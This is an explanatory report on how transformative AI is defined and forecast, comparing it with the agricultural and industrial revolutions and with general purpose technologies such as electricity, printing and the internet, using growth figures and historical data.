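# What counts as a transformative technological change, and how to forecast the next one

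## What is transformative AI, and why does its definition shape the forecast?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists, AI researchers and philanthropic funders use the term when they ask how likely another change of that size is and how soon it might come. Their answers differ by decades. Some of the difference reflects real disagreement about what AI will be able to do and how quickly people will put it to use. Some of it arises because forecasters have different events in mind before they look at any evidence.

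The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky called AI transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He offered this as a rough sketch and added a list of systems that would probably qualify.

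Karnofsky came to the definition of transformative AI as a funder. Open Philanthropy chose its causes partly by how many people a problem affected and how deeply, and it was willing to back projects that were unlikely to succeed if the payoff could be very large. So Karnofsky asked which developments in history had mattered most, and whether anything in a given field could compare with them. He thought most fields had nothing comparable, but that AI might. He left aside debates about machine consciousness and emotions because they made no difference to that judgment.

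Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system can qualify even if it lacks many human abilities. One of Karnofsky's examples is an AI that analyses the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It would qualify if it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky meant the term to be, for the most part, less restrictive than three others. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. High-level machine intelligence can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person.

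That breadth makes transformative AI at least as probable as AGI, provided that a system with human-level abilities would change the world on that scale. Karnofsky thought this likely but not certain. If it is false, AGI could arrive long before transformative AI, or without it. He also said that his forecast relied on there being many paths to transformative AI, some of which do not require anything like a full set of human abilities.

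In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) preferred the term "transformative AI" to AGI for much the same reason, but they found four definitions of it in the literature, all somewhat ambiguous. Dafoe's definition covers AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but it doesn't specify how to measure "radical". Horowitz's covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Read literally, Horowitz's definition includes any chatbot that can both translate a letter and write a program, so it has already been met and can't define a future change to forecast.

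Open Philanthropy reported in a later note that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition took it to mean something much smaller, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound routine. The organisation's own usage has also shifted. Open Philanthropy (2024) described transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence", which brings back the comparison with human minds. Economists also conflate economic impact with human-level ability. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* begins with perhaps the largest economic transformation "since the Industrial Revolution", which could be much smaller than the Industrial Revolution itself, and then turns immediately to machines that match human cognition.

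### The forecast of 2016

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his evidence was weak and that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood. The survey he found most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, asked researchers by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer for a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought, and he gave more weight to long conversations with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were drawing up a list of the core open problems in AI. The list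 did not seem especially long, and it seemed that many of the problems might share solutions. He admitted that outsiders could not check most of this.

In its later note, Open Philanthropy said the date in this forecast refers to when the AI is developed. At that point the AI's impact might be more or less "locked in", even though most of it would still lie ahead. Open Philanthropy compares this with 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been close to certain although few people had felt them. So if the world economy were growing at its ordinary pace in 2036, that would not show that transformative AI had failed to arrive. This is a sensible way to think about causes, but it makes the forecast hard to score, because nobody could be sure it had succeeded until long afterwards.

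### An event, a threshold and a date

A forecast that people can check names an event, a threshold for deciding whether it has happened, and a date by which it should happen. Suppose two economists agree on the whole future course of AI. They expect a system to match people at virtually every cognitive task in 2032, firms to spend the next twenty years reorganising around it, and the world economy to grow by 10% in a year for the first time in 2052. Asked when transformative AI will arrive, one says 2032 because she means human-level performance, while the other says 2052 because he means a changed world economy. Their answers differ only because they define the term differently, so no discovery about AI could resolve the difference.

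The economist Tyler Cowen has given both kinds of answer. In the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he called OpenAI's new model o3 AGI, but added that AGI is "not much of a social event per se" because people will take a long time to use it properly. Two months earlier, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he had guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and denied that this came from pessimism about the models. He therefore dates AGI to 2025 but expects a very different world to take a few decades.

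Public announcements often leave out one of the three parts. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar remark. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. In March Huang had used the word for an AI able to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that benchmark, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AI had not reached AGI by a stricter standard, the versatility of a well-educated adult.

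Halperin also proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises them by roughly a point, so investors who expected 10% growth would push real rates to somewhere near 10%. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021 but are still far below that. This is decent evidence that investors do not expect a transformed economy soon. It is almost no evidence about Astra's abilities, because an AGI of the sort Cowen describes would have little effect on the bond market for years.

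Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave a threshold but no date. In February 2025 he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10 percent", as Tangermann reported in *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*. That threshold is high enough to exclude the Industrial Revolution, when growth averaged below 3% a year according to *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay which argues that technical advances take decades to spread through an economy.

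Even "a changed economy" can refer to several events. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) treat AGI and economic transformation separately and ask what connects them. Introducing the essay, Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, wrote that AI agents' abilities had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed almost unchanged. Part of his explanation is that most benchmarks test what an agent can do by itself, whereas a firm's work also depends on how well agents cooperate. He expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure. If he is right, forecasters who track wages could date the transformation to a different year than those who track employment.

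Loose definitions may explain some of the disagreement about AGI's economic effects, but not all of it. *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay by Cunningham (2026), defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. Cunningham suspects that some economists who expect little change from AGI have something weaker in mind. But he also points to a survey in which experts considered a written scenario of rapid progress, with AI ahead of people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and still forecast only moderate extra growth.

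Cunningham also argues that slow adoption would delay AI's economic effects less than people think. Suppose AI doubles the economy's potential output every year, and actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has more than doubled. On that argument, the twenty years between the two economists' dates would shrink to a few. The result depends entirely on the annual doubling, which he gets by assuming that AI can replace human labour in every job. Anyone who thinks some jobs will still need people can accept his arithmetic and still expect a long delay.

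### Growth, doubling times and odds

Gross world product is the total output of the world economy in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next, adjusted for inflation. Because growth compounds, a rate is easier to understand as a doubling time, the number of years the economy takes to double in size. For a growth rate g, written as a decimal, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

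| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.5 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 6.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 190 |

Adding Cowen's half a percentage point to 2% growth would cut the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28. Few people would notice the difference from one year to the next. If the economy grew 30% a year, a child born today would start school in an economy almost four times as large.

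Output can grow because there are more workers and machines, or because the same workers and machines produce more. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and its growth is the part of output growth that added inputs do not explain. A standard textbook formula writes output as A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. Cunningham uses a model of this kind and treats AI as extra labour. If L doubles while K and A stay the same, output rises by about 59%. (His draft gives the increase as a third, which does not follow from the labour share of two-thirds that he assumes.) If AI also does research that yields better methods, A rises too.

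The remaining terms concern probability. A family that wants to know how long a new kitchen will take can add up the days for the plumbing, wiring and tiles. This is the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself. The family can also take the outside view and ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Those kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases to which the family compares its own. The share of them that took more than three months is the base rate for taking that long.

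The median of a forecast is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Karnofsky's 10% by 2036 is not a median, so someone could agree with it and still think that transformative AI probably won't arrive before the next century. In surveys, "median" can also mean the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Müller and Bostrom's figure of 2024 was a median in this sense, because it was the middle answer to a question asking for the year by which the chance would reach 10%.

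### The standard of size and the source of odds

In his post, Karnofsky uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions to set how large a change must be to count as transformative. He also treats them as evidence that such changes happen. There have been two in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented. He added that each revolution had sped up innovation and growth, which arguably made further transitions more likely.

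A reader can accept the revolutions as a measure of how large a transformative change must be and still doubt that they show how likely one is. Two transitions in 10,000 years give an average probability of 0.4% per 20-year period, while one transition in the last 300 years gives nearly 7%. The higher figure is suspect because the 300-year period begins shortly before the event it counts. The lower one is suspect if Karnofsky is right that the pace of change has quickened. Karnofsky made neither calculation, and both results are below 10%. He based his own figure more on the inside view, meaning his advisers' views of the open problems in AI.

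Anyone who forecasts transformative AI must choose which past changes set the standard for "transformative" and, separately, which past cases to use to estimate the odds. A forecaster could keep the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the standard but take the odds from the record of other ambitious research goals, or from the decades that electricity needed to spread. Other standards are possible too. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) began his account of the rise of AI with spoken language, about 300,000 years ago, and then writing, about 5,500 years ago. If those changes were as transformative as farming and industry, economic growth is a poor test of what counts, because neither appears as a jump in output figures.

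*Career decisions if you take AGI seriously*, a forum post, makes the bleaker claim that AI has no base rate, because no earlier technology took on the full range of cognitive work at once, and that forecasters are really disagreeing about which analogy to trust. The point about analogies seems right, but the one about base rates is too strong. Every reference class has a base rate, and forecasters lack an agreed reason to prefer one class to another.

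## How much did the agricultural and industrial revolutions change?

Karnofsky's definition compares transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), his colleague Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure how much the industrial revolution changed human life, and concluded that nothing else in recorded history came close. He said little about the agricultural revolution because it mostly predates written records and he had very few figures for it.

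### Muehlhauser's six measures

Muehlhauser began with a list of things that make a life go well: happiness, health, money, good relationships and the power to live as one wants. He divided power into energy, technology and political freedom. For each item he looked for estimates reaching back to about 1000 BC, charted them up to 2000, and compared the years before 1760 with those after 1800. Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution from about 1760 to 1830.

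He had to leave out happiness and relationships, because researchers have measured them only recently. He was unsure what the missing figures would show. People living today in conditions like those of the pre-industrial poor report low life satisfaction, but people also get used to their circumstances, and those who had never known anything better may have been content enough. His conclusion therefore covers health, wealth and power, and is of little use to someone who cares mainly about happiness.

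| Measure | Before the industrial revolution | After it | Basis of the early figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | About 36 years above the old peak by 2000 | A line through historians' rough range |
| GDP per person (1990 dollars) | 90 to 200 | 6,539 in 2000 | An inference from population growth |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | Steep fall | Estimates begin in 1820 |
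| Energy captured per person per day | Very slow rise | Steep rise after 1800 | One historian's estimates for the leading societies of East and West |
| War-making capacity (top score 250) | Below 0.2 until 1600 | 250 for the West in 2000 | The same historian's scores |
| Share of people living in democracies | 0.69% in 1800 | Steep rise | The dataset begins in 1800 |

Average life expectancy across the world may have changed by about 5 years over almost three thousand years before the industrial revolution. It later rose by 36 years, more than seven times as much. By comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. Extreme poverty has also fallen, from the vast majority of people in the early nineteenth century to below 10% today, according to an essay for the Hoover Institution.

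The strangest measure is war-making capacity, which Muehlhauser took from the historian Ian Morris as a stand-in for technology in general. He reasoned that a society that can fly bombs across the world within hours can do the same with people and goods. Wars also left unusually good records.

Muehlhauser looked for disasters on the same scale and found none. He estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, more than any other catastrophe on his list, but he found no lasting effect on the long-run trends.

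The long flat stretch of Muehlhauser's charts depends heavily on assumptions, as he largely acknowledges. For life expectancy and poverty, he drew gently sloping lines where he had no continuous data. For democracy, he entered zero for every year before 1800. His data on energy and war-making come from Morris, who covered only the most developed societies of each period. Six lines that bend together around 1800 are therefore weaker evidence than six independent records. Still, the early figures would have to be badly wrong to change the main result. Every regional estimate of ancient or medieval life expectancy that Muehlhauser found was below 45 years, and the world average in 2000 was about 66.

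### Where the income figures come from

The GDP figures come from economist Brad DeLong's *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C. - Present* (1998). In his preferred series, world output per person stays between about 90 and 200 dollars until 1800, then rises 34-fold over the next two centuries, reaching 300 dollars in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

Nobody has direct data on world income before 1820, so DeLong inferred it from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when incomes were higher. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more income per person. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. This assumption follows Thomas Malthus's theory that, in a poor farming society, extra food leads to extra people until everyone is back near subsistence.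 When he reprinted the paper as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote of this method that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air".

He also made a large adjustment for new goods. Ordinary GDP estimates ignore the fact that nobody in 1800 could buy a telephone or an antibiotic at any price. DeLong guessed that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and so multiplied growth since then by roughly four. He called this somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without it:

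| Year | With the new-goods adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 195 | 722 |
| 1850 | 300 | 788 |
| 1900 | 679 | 1,263 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 6,103 |

Without DeLong's adjustment for new goods, income per person rises about 8.5-fold after 1800 instead of 34-fold. Growth between 1800 and 1850 is 9% instead of 54%, which removes most of the sharp acceleration in the early nineteenth century. DeLong's reason for adjusting is sound, since few people would accept a modern income if they could buy only goods available in 1800, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

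Some historians reject the exercise altogether. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a blog post by an ancient historian, objects that people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money, so GDP is the wrong measure. The population figures are also poor, with serious estimates differing by a factor of three for the Roman Empire under Augustus and by a factor of twenty for the Americas in 1492. The post adds that compilers of world totals often assumed steady exponential growth and chose numbers to fit, so citing those totals as evidence of such growth is circular.

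Using other datasets does little to avoid this problem. What We Owe the Future's research note *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only DeLong's series and the Maddison Project as long-run estimates made with something close to the best methods. For the years before 1500, the economist Angus Maddison relied heavily on a population atlas by McEvedy and Jones, one of the works the blog post criticises.

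These objections rule out any argument that depends on whether people were richer in AD 200 than in 1300, but they weaken the contrast between the periods before and after 1800 much less. Jongman, a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks pre-industrial incomes ranged from near subsistence to about three times that level, depending on the region and period. Even that range is much smaller than an 8.5-fold rise in average world income.

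### A slow revolution

The British would hardly have noticed growth speeding up during the industrial revolution, even though the change looks sudden and huge on a chart covering three thousand years. Clark Nardinelli's article for Econlib gives the economic historian N. F. R. Crafts's estimates of British income per person, in 1970 US dollars. The growth rates and doubling times below follow from those estimates.

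| Period | Income per person | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | $400 to $430 | 0.2% | 383 years |
| 1800–1830 | $430 to $500 | 0.5% | 138 years |
| 1830–1860 | $500 to $800 | 1.6% | 44 years |

Over the seventy years that textbooks call the industrial revolution, British incomes rose by a quarter. Someone born in 1760 would have turned 40 in a country only 7.5% richer per person. Rapid growth began around the end of that period.

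Many people's lives may have got worse in the meantime. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) combines wages, life expectancy, working hours and inequality into one index for England. By this measure, welfare fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, then rose by about 0.7% a year until 1850. Life expectancy increased by five years before 1800, enough to make up for falling wages but not for longer hours and rising inequality as well. Over the whole period, the working year grew from roughly 2,500 hours to 3,200.

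According to Nardinelli, economists no longer seriously dispute that industrialisation eventually made ordinary people better off, but they still argue about when. The poorest 65% of the British population saw their share of national income fall from 29% in 1760 to 25% in 1860, but national income per person doubled, so their average income rose by more than 70%.

Historians also disagree about whether there was a sudden change at all. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates total factor productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Wages could rise without any gain in productivity. After the Black Death killed much of the workforce, the survivors earned more because they had more land each, although they farmed no better than before. The paper therefore estimates how wages normally moved with population and counts only departures from that pattern as changes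 in productivity. Wages and population were almost exactly the same in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity had probably not grown in between. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together. The paper estimates that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

Other historians choose different dates. Broadberry and colleagues, whose estimates Bouscasse and colleagues review, see slow but steady growth in British income per person from 1270. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, interprets newer Dutch and British data as showing short bursts of growth, each followed by long stagnation. He sees no sustained strong growth before 1750, and perhaps none before 1800. The proposed dates are centuries apart, but the disputed early growth was very slow. At 2% a decade, productivity takes 350 years to double. An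 earlier start would therefore make the change around 1800 less abrupt without much reducing the rise that followed.

The cause of that rise is harder to establish. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause of all six changes. He found this plausible but wasn't sure he should call it probable. Most of the improvements came decades after 1830, which he suggests is because industry took time to spread beyond Western Europe and its benefits took decades to reach people in each region. English health doesn't fit this explanation well, since by Gallardo Albarrán's figures life expectancy rose before 1800 and then stalled for fifty years while wages grew. But slow income growth may understate technology's effect. Nardinelli describes a simulation by the economic historian Joel Mokyr in which, without the new technology, population growth could have made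 the British substantially poorer between 1760 and 1830.

### The "fourth industrial revolution"

Muehlhauser charted the same six measures again in 2019, in the Open Philanthropy note on how readers misunderstood Karnofsky's definition. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually count electricity and mass production as the second and computers as the third. On his chart, neither caused a change like the one that followed the first. A fourth revolution the size of the second or third would therefore fall far short of what Open Philanthropy means by "transformative."

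This reasoning works for the bend in the curves but is less convincing for the total rise. In DeLong's series without the new-goods adjustment, income per person grew 1.7-fold in the nineteenth century and 4.8-fold in the twentieth. World life expectancy more than doubled after 1900. Most of the improvement that makes the industrial revolution look so large came while people were adopting electricity, modern medicine and, later, computers. Muehlhauser's chart cannot show how much of that improvement would have happened with steam and textile machinery alone. Whether any later general purpose technology was as important as the industrial revolution is a separate question.

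### Farming by the same measures

The agricultural revolution has no agreed starting date. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) reports that people in the Levant were forming long-term settlements and gathering wild grain about 20,000 years ago. Villages and towns appeared in the Levant, China, India and West Africa between 12,000 and 5,000 years ago, and people in different regions domesticated plants and animals independently. Even within one region, the change could take millennia. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* reports that food production in India began to replace foraging about 8,000 years ago but did not become the main way of living in the fertile north until 4,000 years, or perhaps 160 generations, later.

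Farming may have made life worse for the average person. Archaeologists can estimate height from bones, and short adults often had too little food or too much disease as children. In the 1980s researchers reported that people became shorter when they took up farming. The review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* finds that later work has largely confirmed this, with some exceptions. Early farmers ate a narrower diet, faced more risk of famine and lived in settlements where infections spread easily. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth among early farmers, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. In South Asia men became about 9 cm shorter, according to an estimate in *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*.

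Farming may not have caused all of the decline in body size. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that in many regions people were already getting smaller before they farmed. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* uses ancient DNA to show that European hunter-gatherers had genes for tallness, which became less common when farming arrived. Some of the fall in height in Europe could therefore reflect the farmers' ancestry rather than their diet.

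The size of the loss of height is also uncertain. DeLong wrote that men averaged about 175 cm before farming and 160 cm after it. The ancient historian's blog post puts typical men in premodern Europe and the Mediterranean at 165 to 170 cm. Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, gives 160 to 168 cm for men before farming and similar or slightly greater heights for later Europeans, which would mean no loss. The skeletal studies are better evidence than these broad averages because they compare people within a region, and most point to a decline.

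Karnofsky nevertheless thinks farming lowered the average quality of life. He found no clear gain in life expectancy, which is about 35 years among modern hunter-gatherers and was much the same in eighteenth-century Sweden. Estimates from skeletons are closer to 20 years for prehistoric people, but the researchers he cites doubt that figure. He also believes settled societies had more slavery, more powerful rulers and perhaps twice the rate of violent death. He offers all this as a best guess that new evidence could easily overturn.

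By most of Muehlhauser's measures, the agricultural revolution scores close to zero or below. Nearly everyone was extremely poor both before and after it, and political freedom probably declined. Energy is the clearest exception, since farmers obtained more of it in total, though their diet was poorer. Military power must have grown too, but modern weapons dominate Morris's scale so heavily that the gain barely shows.

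The main change was population growth. Wells and Stock offer an explanation of how the population could grow while health declined. A body has limited energy to divide between growing, maintaining itself, fighting disease and having children. They propose that settled life, with its steady calories and frequent infections, favoured people whose bodies used more energy for immunity and reproduction and less for growth. On this account, people became shorter, but women had children at shorter intervals, and the extra births outnumbered any extra deaths.

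### What the two revolutions have in common

DeLong's tables cover both revolutions, so they allow a rough comparison. The figures here leave out the new-goods adjustment.

| | Farming, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Industry, 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | × 42.5 | × 7 |
| Output per person | × 1.2 | × 8.5 |
| Total output | × 50 | × 59 |

Total output grew by a similar multiple after both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. After farming began, almost all the growth came from more people, and output doubled about once every 1,800 years. After industrialisation, growth came from both more people and higher incomes, and output doubled every 34 years. Both rates were fast compared with the 15,000 years before farming, when output grew by only about 20% in total.

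The farming column is much less reliable than the other. AD 1 is an arbitrary end date, DeLong inferred the incomes from the populations, and one estimate of the population in 5000 BC is eight times the usual figure. But the general pattern does not depend on exact numbers, because a few million foragers could not have produced as much in total as 170 million people living mainly by farming.

The two revolutions most clearly share a large and lasting increase in the scale and pace of human production. Ordinary lives took decades to improve after industrialisation, and may not have improved for thousands of years after farming began. Karnofsky's definition covers a transition comparable to either revolution. If AI multiplied world output while most people lived no longer, stayed just as poor and had no more freedom, the change would still be comparable to the agricultural revolution and so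 meet the definition, even though three of Muehlhauser's six lines would stay flat.

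## Which other technologies count as transformative?

People often call electricity, printing and nuclear weapons transformative, although it is doubtful that any of them changed the world as much as farming or industry did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noticed that writers on AI policy used the word for changes of very different sizes, and they proposed a framework that separates the sizes and gives a historical example of each.

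### Three levels of change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a technology transformative if it changes an important part of society in a way that people could not, in practice, undo. Governments could dismantle every nuclear weapon, but they would still know how to build them, so war between great powers will never be what it was before 1945. Habit can also make a change hard to undo. Many people think the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s, has a poor layout, but so much now depends on it that a switch is very unlikely.

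A change can be irreversible without being very important, as the keyboard shows. The framework therefore also ranks changes by breadth, which is how much of society a change reaches, and extremity, which is how large the change is over a short time.

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One important domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
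| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Most important aspects of life, by enough to bend long-run measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Only Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level matches Karnofsky's definition. They would call AI that mattered as much as electricity "transformative", but he would not. They thought it plausible that AI would reach this middle level within a decade. Someone could agree with them and still put the chance of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense by 2036 well below his estimate of 10%.

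Farming fits the radical level awkwardly, because it took thousands of years to spread even within single regions. An earlier draft of the framework, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, had another dimension, fundamentality, that suited farming better. It measured how far a change alters the basic ways in which people live, work and organise. The draft suggests that farming may have been the most fundamental change in history, because it led to settled civilisation, while the industrial revolution was probably the most extreme. Judged only on breadth and extremity, farming qualifies as radical if a few thousand years counts as a short time, as perhaps it does compared with the much longer period of foraging before it.

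### General purpose technologies

The middle level draws on an older idea from economics, the general purpose technology. Such a technology improves greatly over time, becomes widely used, and comes to have many uses and many spillovers. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the term in a 1995 paper, which stressed that such a technology encourages invention in other industries. For instance, better electric motors give toolmakers a reason to design new machines, which create a market for still better motors.

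Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar applied the idea to all of history in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. They listed 24 single, recognisable technologies that began with much room for improvement, spread through most of the economy, came to have many uses and produced many spillovers.

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting, wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
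| Middle Ages to 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Factory system, steam engine, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

An article in the Journal of Futures Studies (2018) notes that some of the 24 entries on the list were only candidates, because their economic effects had not yet arrived, and that the list was never meant to be complete. Other scholars accept only two or three general purpose technologies since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, with less confidence, information technology. Fourteen of the 24 entries date from roughly the last 250 years, so a forecaster who counts them all as transformative will think such changes are far more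 common than Karnofsky did.

The list's compilers later set out their criteria more fully. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six features:

- It improves together with the technologies that support it, as computers help engineers design better chips.
- It makes possible many inventions that would otherwise be unworkable or too expensive.
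- Some of those inventions change economic, political or social life.
- It has no close substitute in many or most of its uses.
- People apply it across much or all of the economy.
- It starts out crude, often with few uses, and develops from there.

These features come in degrees. The electronic computer clearly wasn't a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but it didn't become one in any particular year. Hydrogen fuel cells have much of the potential of a general purpose technology, but engineers have not yet made them efficient enough for wide use.

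Economists disagree about whether a general purpose technology must also have a visible effect on the whole economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau include a "protracted aggregate impact" in their definition. Bekar and colleagues leave it out because they want to ask when such technologies raise growth and when they don't. Their example is the laser. Astronomers, surgeons and shops all use it, and many inventions depend on it, but lasers fitted into the existing economy without much disruption.

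On this view, a general purpose technology is one with six technical features, whereas Karnofsky defines transformative AI by the size of its effects. AI could therefore have all six and still change the world no more than the laser did.

Other scholars group inventions into waves. The table lists the five "technological transformations" of Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist, with the general purpose technologies that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone match to each.

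| Period | Main change | General purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | From water power to large-scale use of coal | Steam power |
| 1825–1850 | Steam applied to textiles and railways | Factories, railways |
| 1860–1900 | Steel, mechanised manufacturing, lighting, telephones, motors | Electricity, internal combustion engine |
| 1930–1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics | Mass production |
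| From 1980 | Computers merge with telecommunications | Computer, internet |

The economist Carlota Perez also counts five, with slightly different dates, and calls them technological revolutions. Ayres treats his first two transformations together as the industrial revolution. So a forecaster who expects AI to be "the next technological revolution" in Ayres's or Perez's sense expects a kind of change that has happened about every fifty years, which may be only part of what Karnofsky had in mind.

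### Eight hard cases

Most historical changes pass some of these tests and fail others. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone discuss nuclear weapons, electricity and the internet. This report applies their criteria to the other cases below.

| Case | Irreversible in practice? | Broad? | Extreme? | On the list of 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Yes | Eventually | Too slow | Yes |
| Printing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
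| Black Death | Apparently not | Yes | Yes, briefly | No, not a technology |
| Scientific Revolution | Yes | Eventually | Only through later inventions | No, not a technology |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes, in warfare | No |
| Green Revolution | Probably | Depends on the meaning of "broad" | No | No |
| Internet | Yes | Yes | Not so far | Yes |

Writing does well on every criterion except speed. People were using it for trade and records by about 3200 BC, and law, science and government came to depend on it, but it took thousands of years to reach most people. Muehlhauser's charts of human well-being can't show whether writing changed any long-run trend, because they begin in 1000 BC, more than two thousand years after people started using it. Ranking writing with farming requires judging how much of later history would have been impossible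 without it.

The charts show no bend in the three centuries after printing spread through Europe, which is good evidence against putting it at the radical level. Whether printing is even a general purpose technology depends on the definition. Bekar and colleagues offer a narrow definition, which requires many uses, and a wider one, which they prefer and which requires only that most of the economy uses the technology. Printing has a single use, reproducing text and images, so it qualifies only under the wider definition.

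Reviewing the book in *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) objected that electricity goes into making countless other goods, while a press only reproduces information. He also asked why ships are on the list when the screw, which almost every machine needs, is not. Bekar and colleagues answer that screws have close substitutes in all their uses. But how close a substitute seems depends on how narrowly one defines the use. For some of their trade with Asia, merchants could send goods overland, at greater cost, instead of using three-masted ships. The ship passes the test because the test considers only ocean crossings.

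The Black Death was sudden and enormous, but its measurable effects faded. Muehlhauser found no lasting change even in world population, and English wages eventually fell back. A disaster might also have prevented a transformation that would otherwise have come, and this would not show up on any chart. Muehlhauser doubted that this had happened, because an industrial revolution seems to need several conditions at once and he saw little sign that all of them were in place. He roughly guesses that a catastrophe would need to kill about 15% of humanity within three decades before he would seriously worry about a lasting reversal, and the Black Death killed under 10%. The plague may still have permanently changed laws and institutions in ways that his measures miss.

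The Scientific Revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries fails the economists' test for a different reason. Bekar and colleagues distinguish technologies from general purpose principles, which people use to develop many technologies. Mechanical advantage is a principle, and knowing how to make a lever that exploits it is a technology. By this rule, Newton's mechanics is a principle and can't be on the list. Yet, as Mokyr reports, the 2005 book argues that modern science set Europe apart and led to sustained growth, while steam power was a relatively minor factor in the industrial revolution. If so, the list leaves out something more important than most of its entries. Mokyr broadly agreed that industrial growth would have died out without a continuing increase in useful knowledge, though he was less sure that "modern science" was the right name for it.

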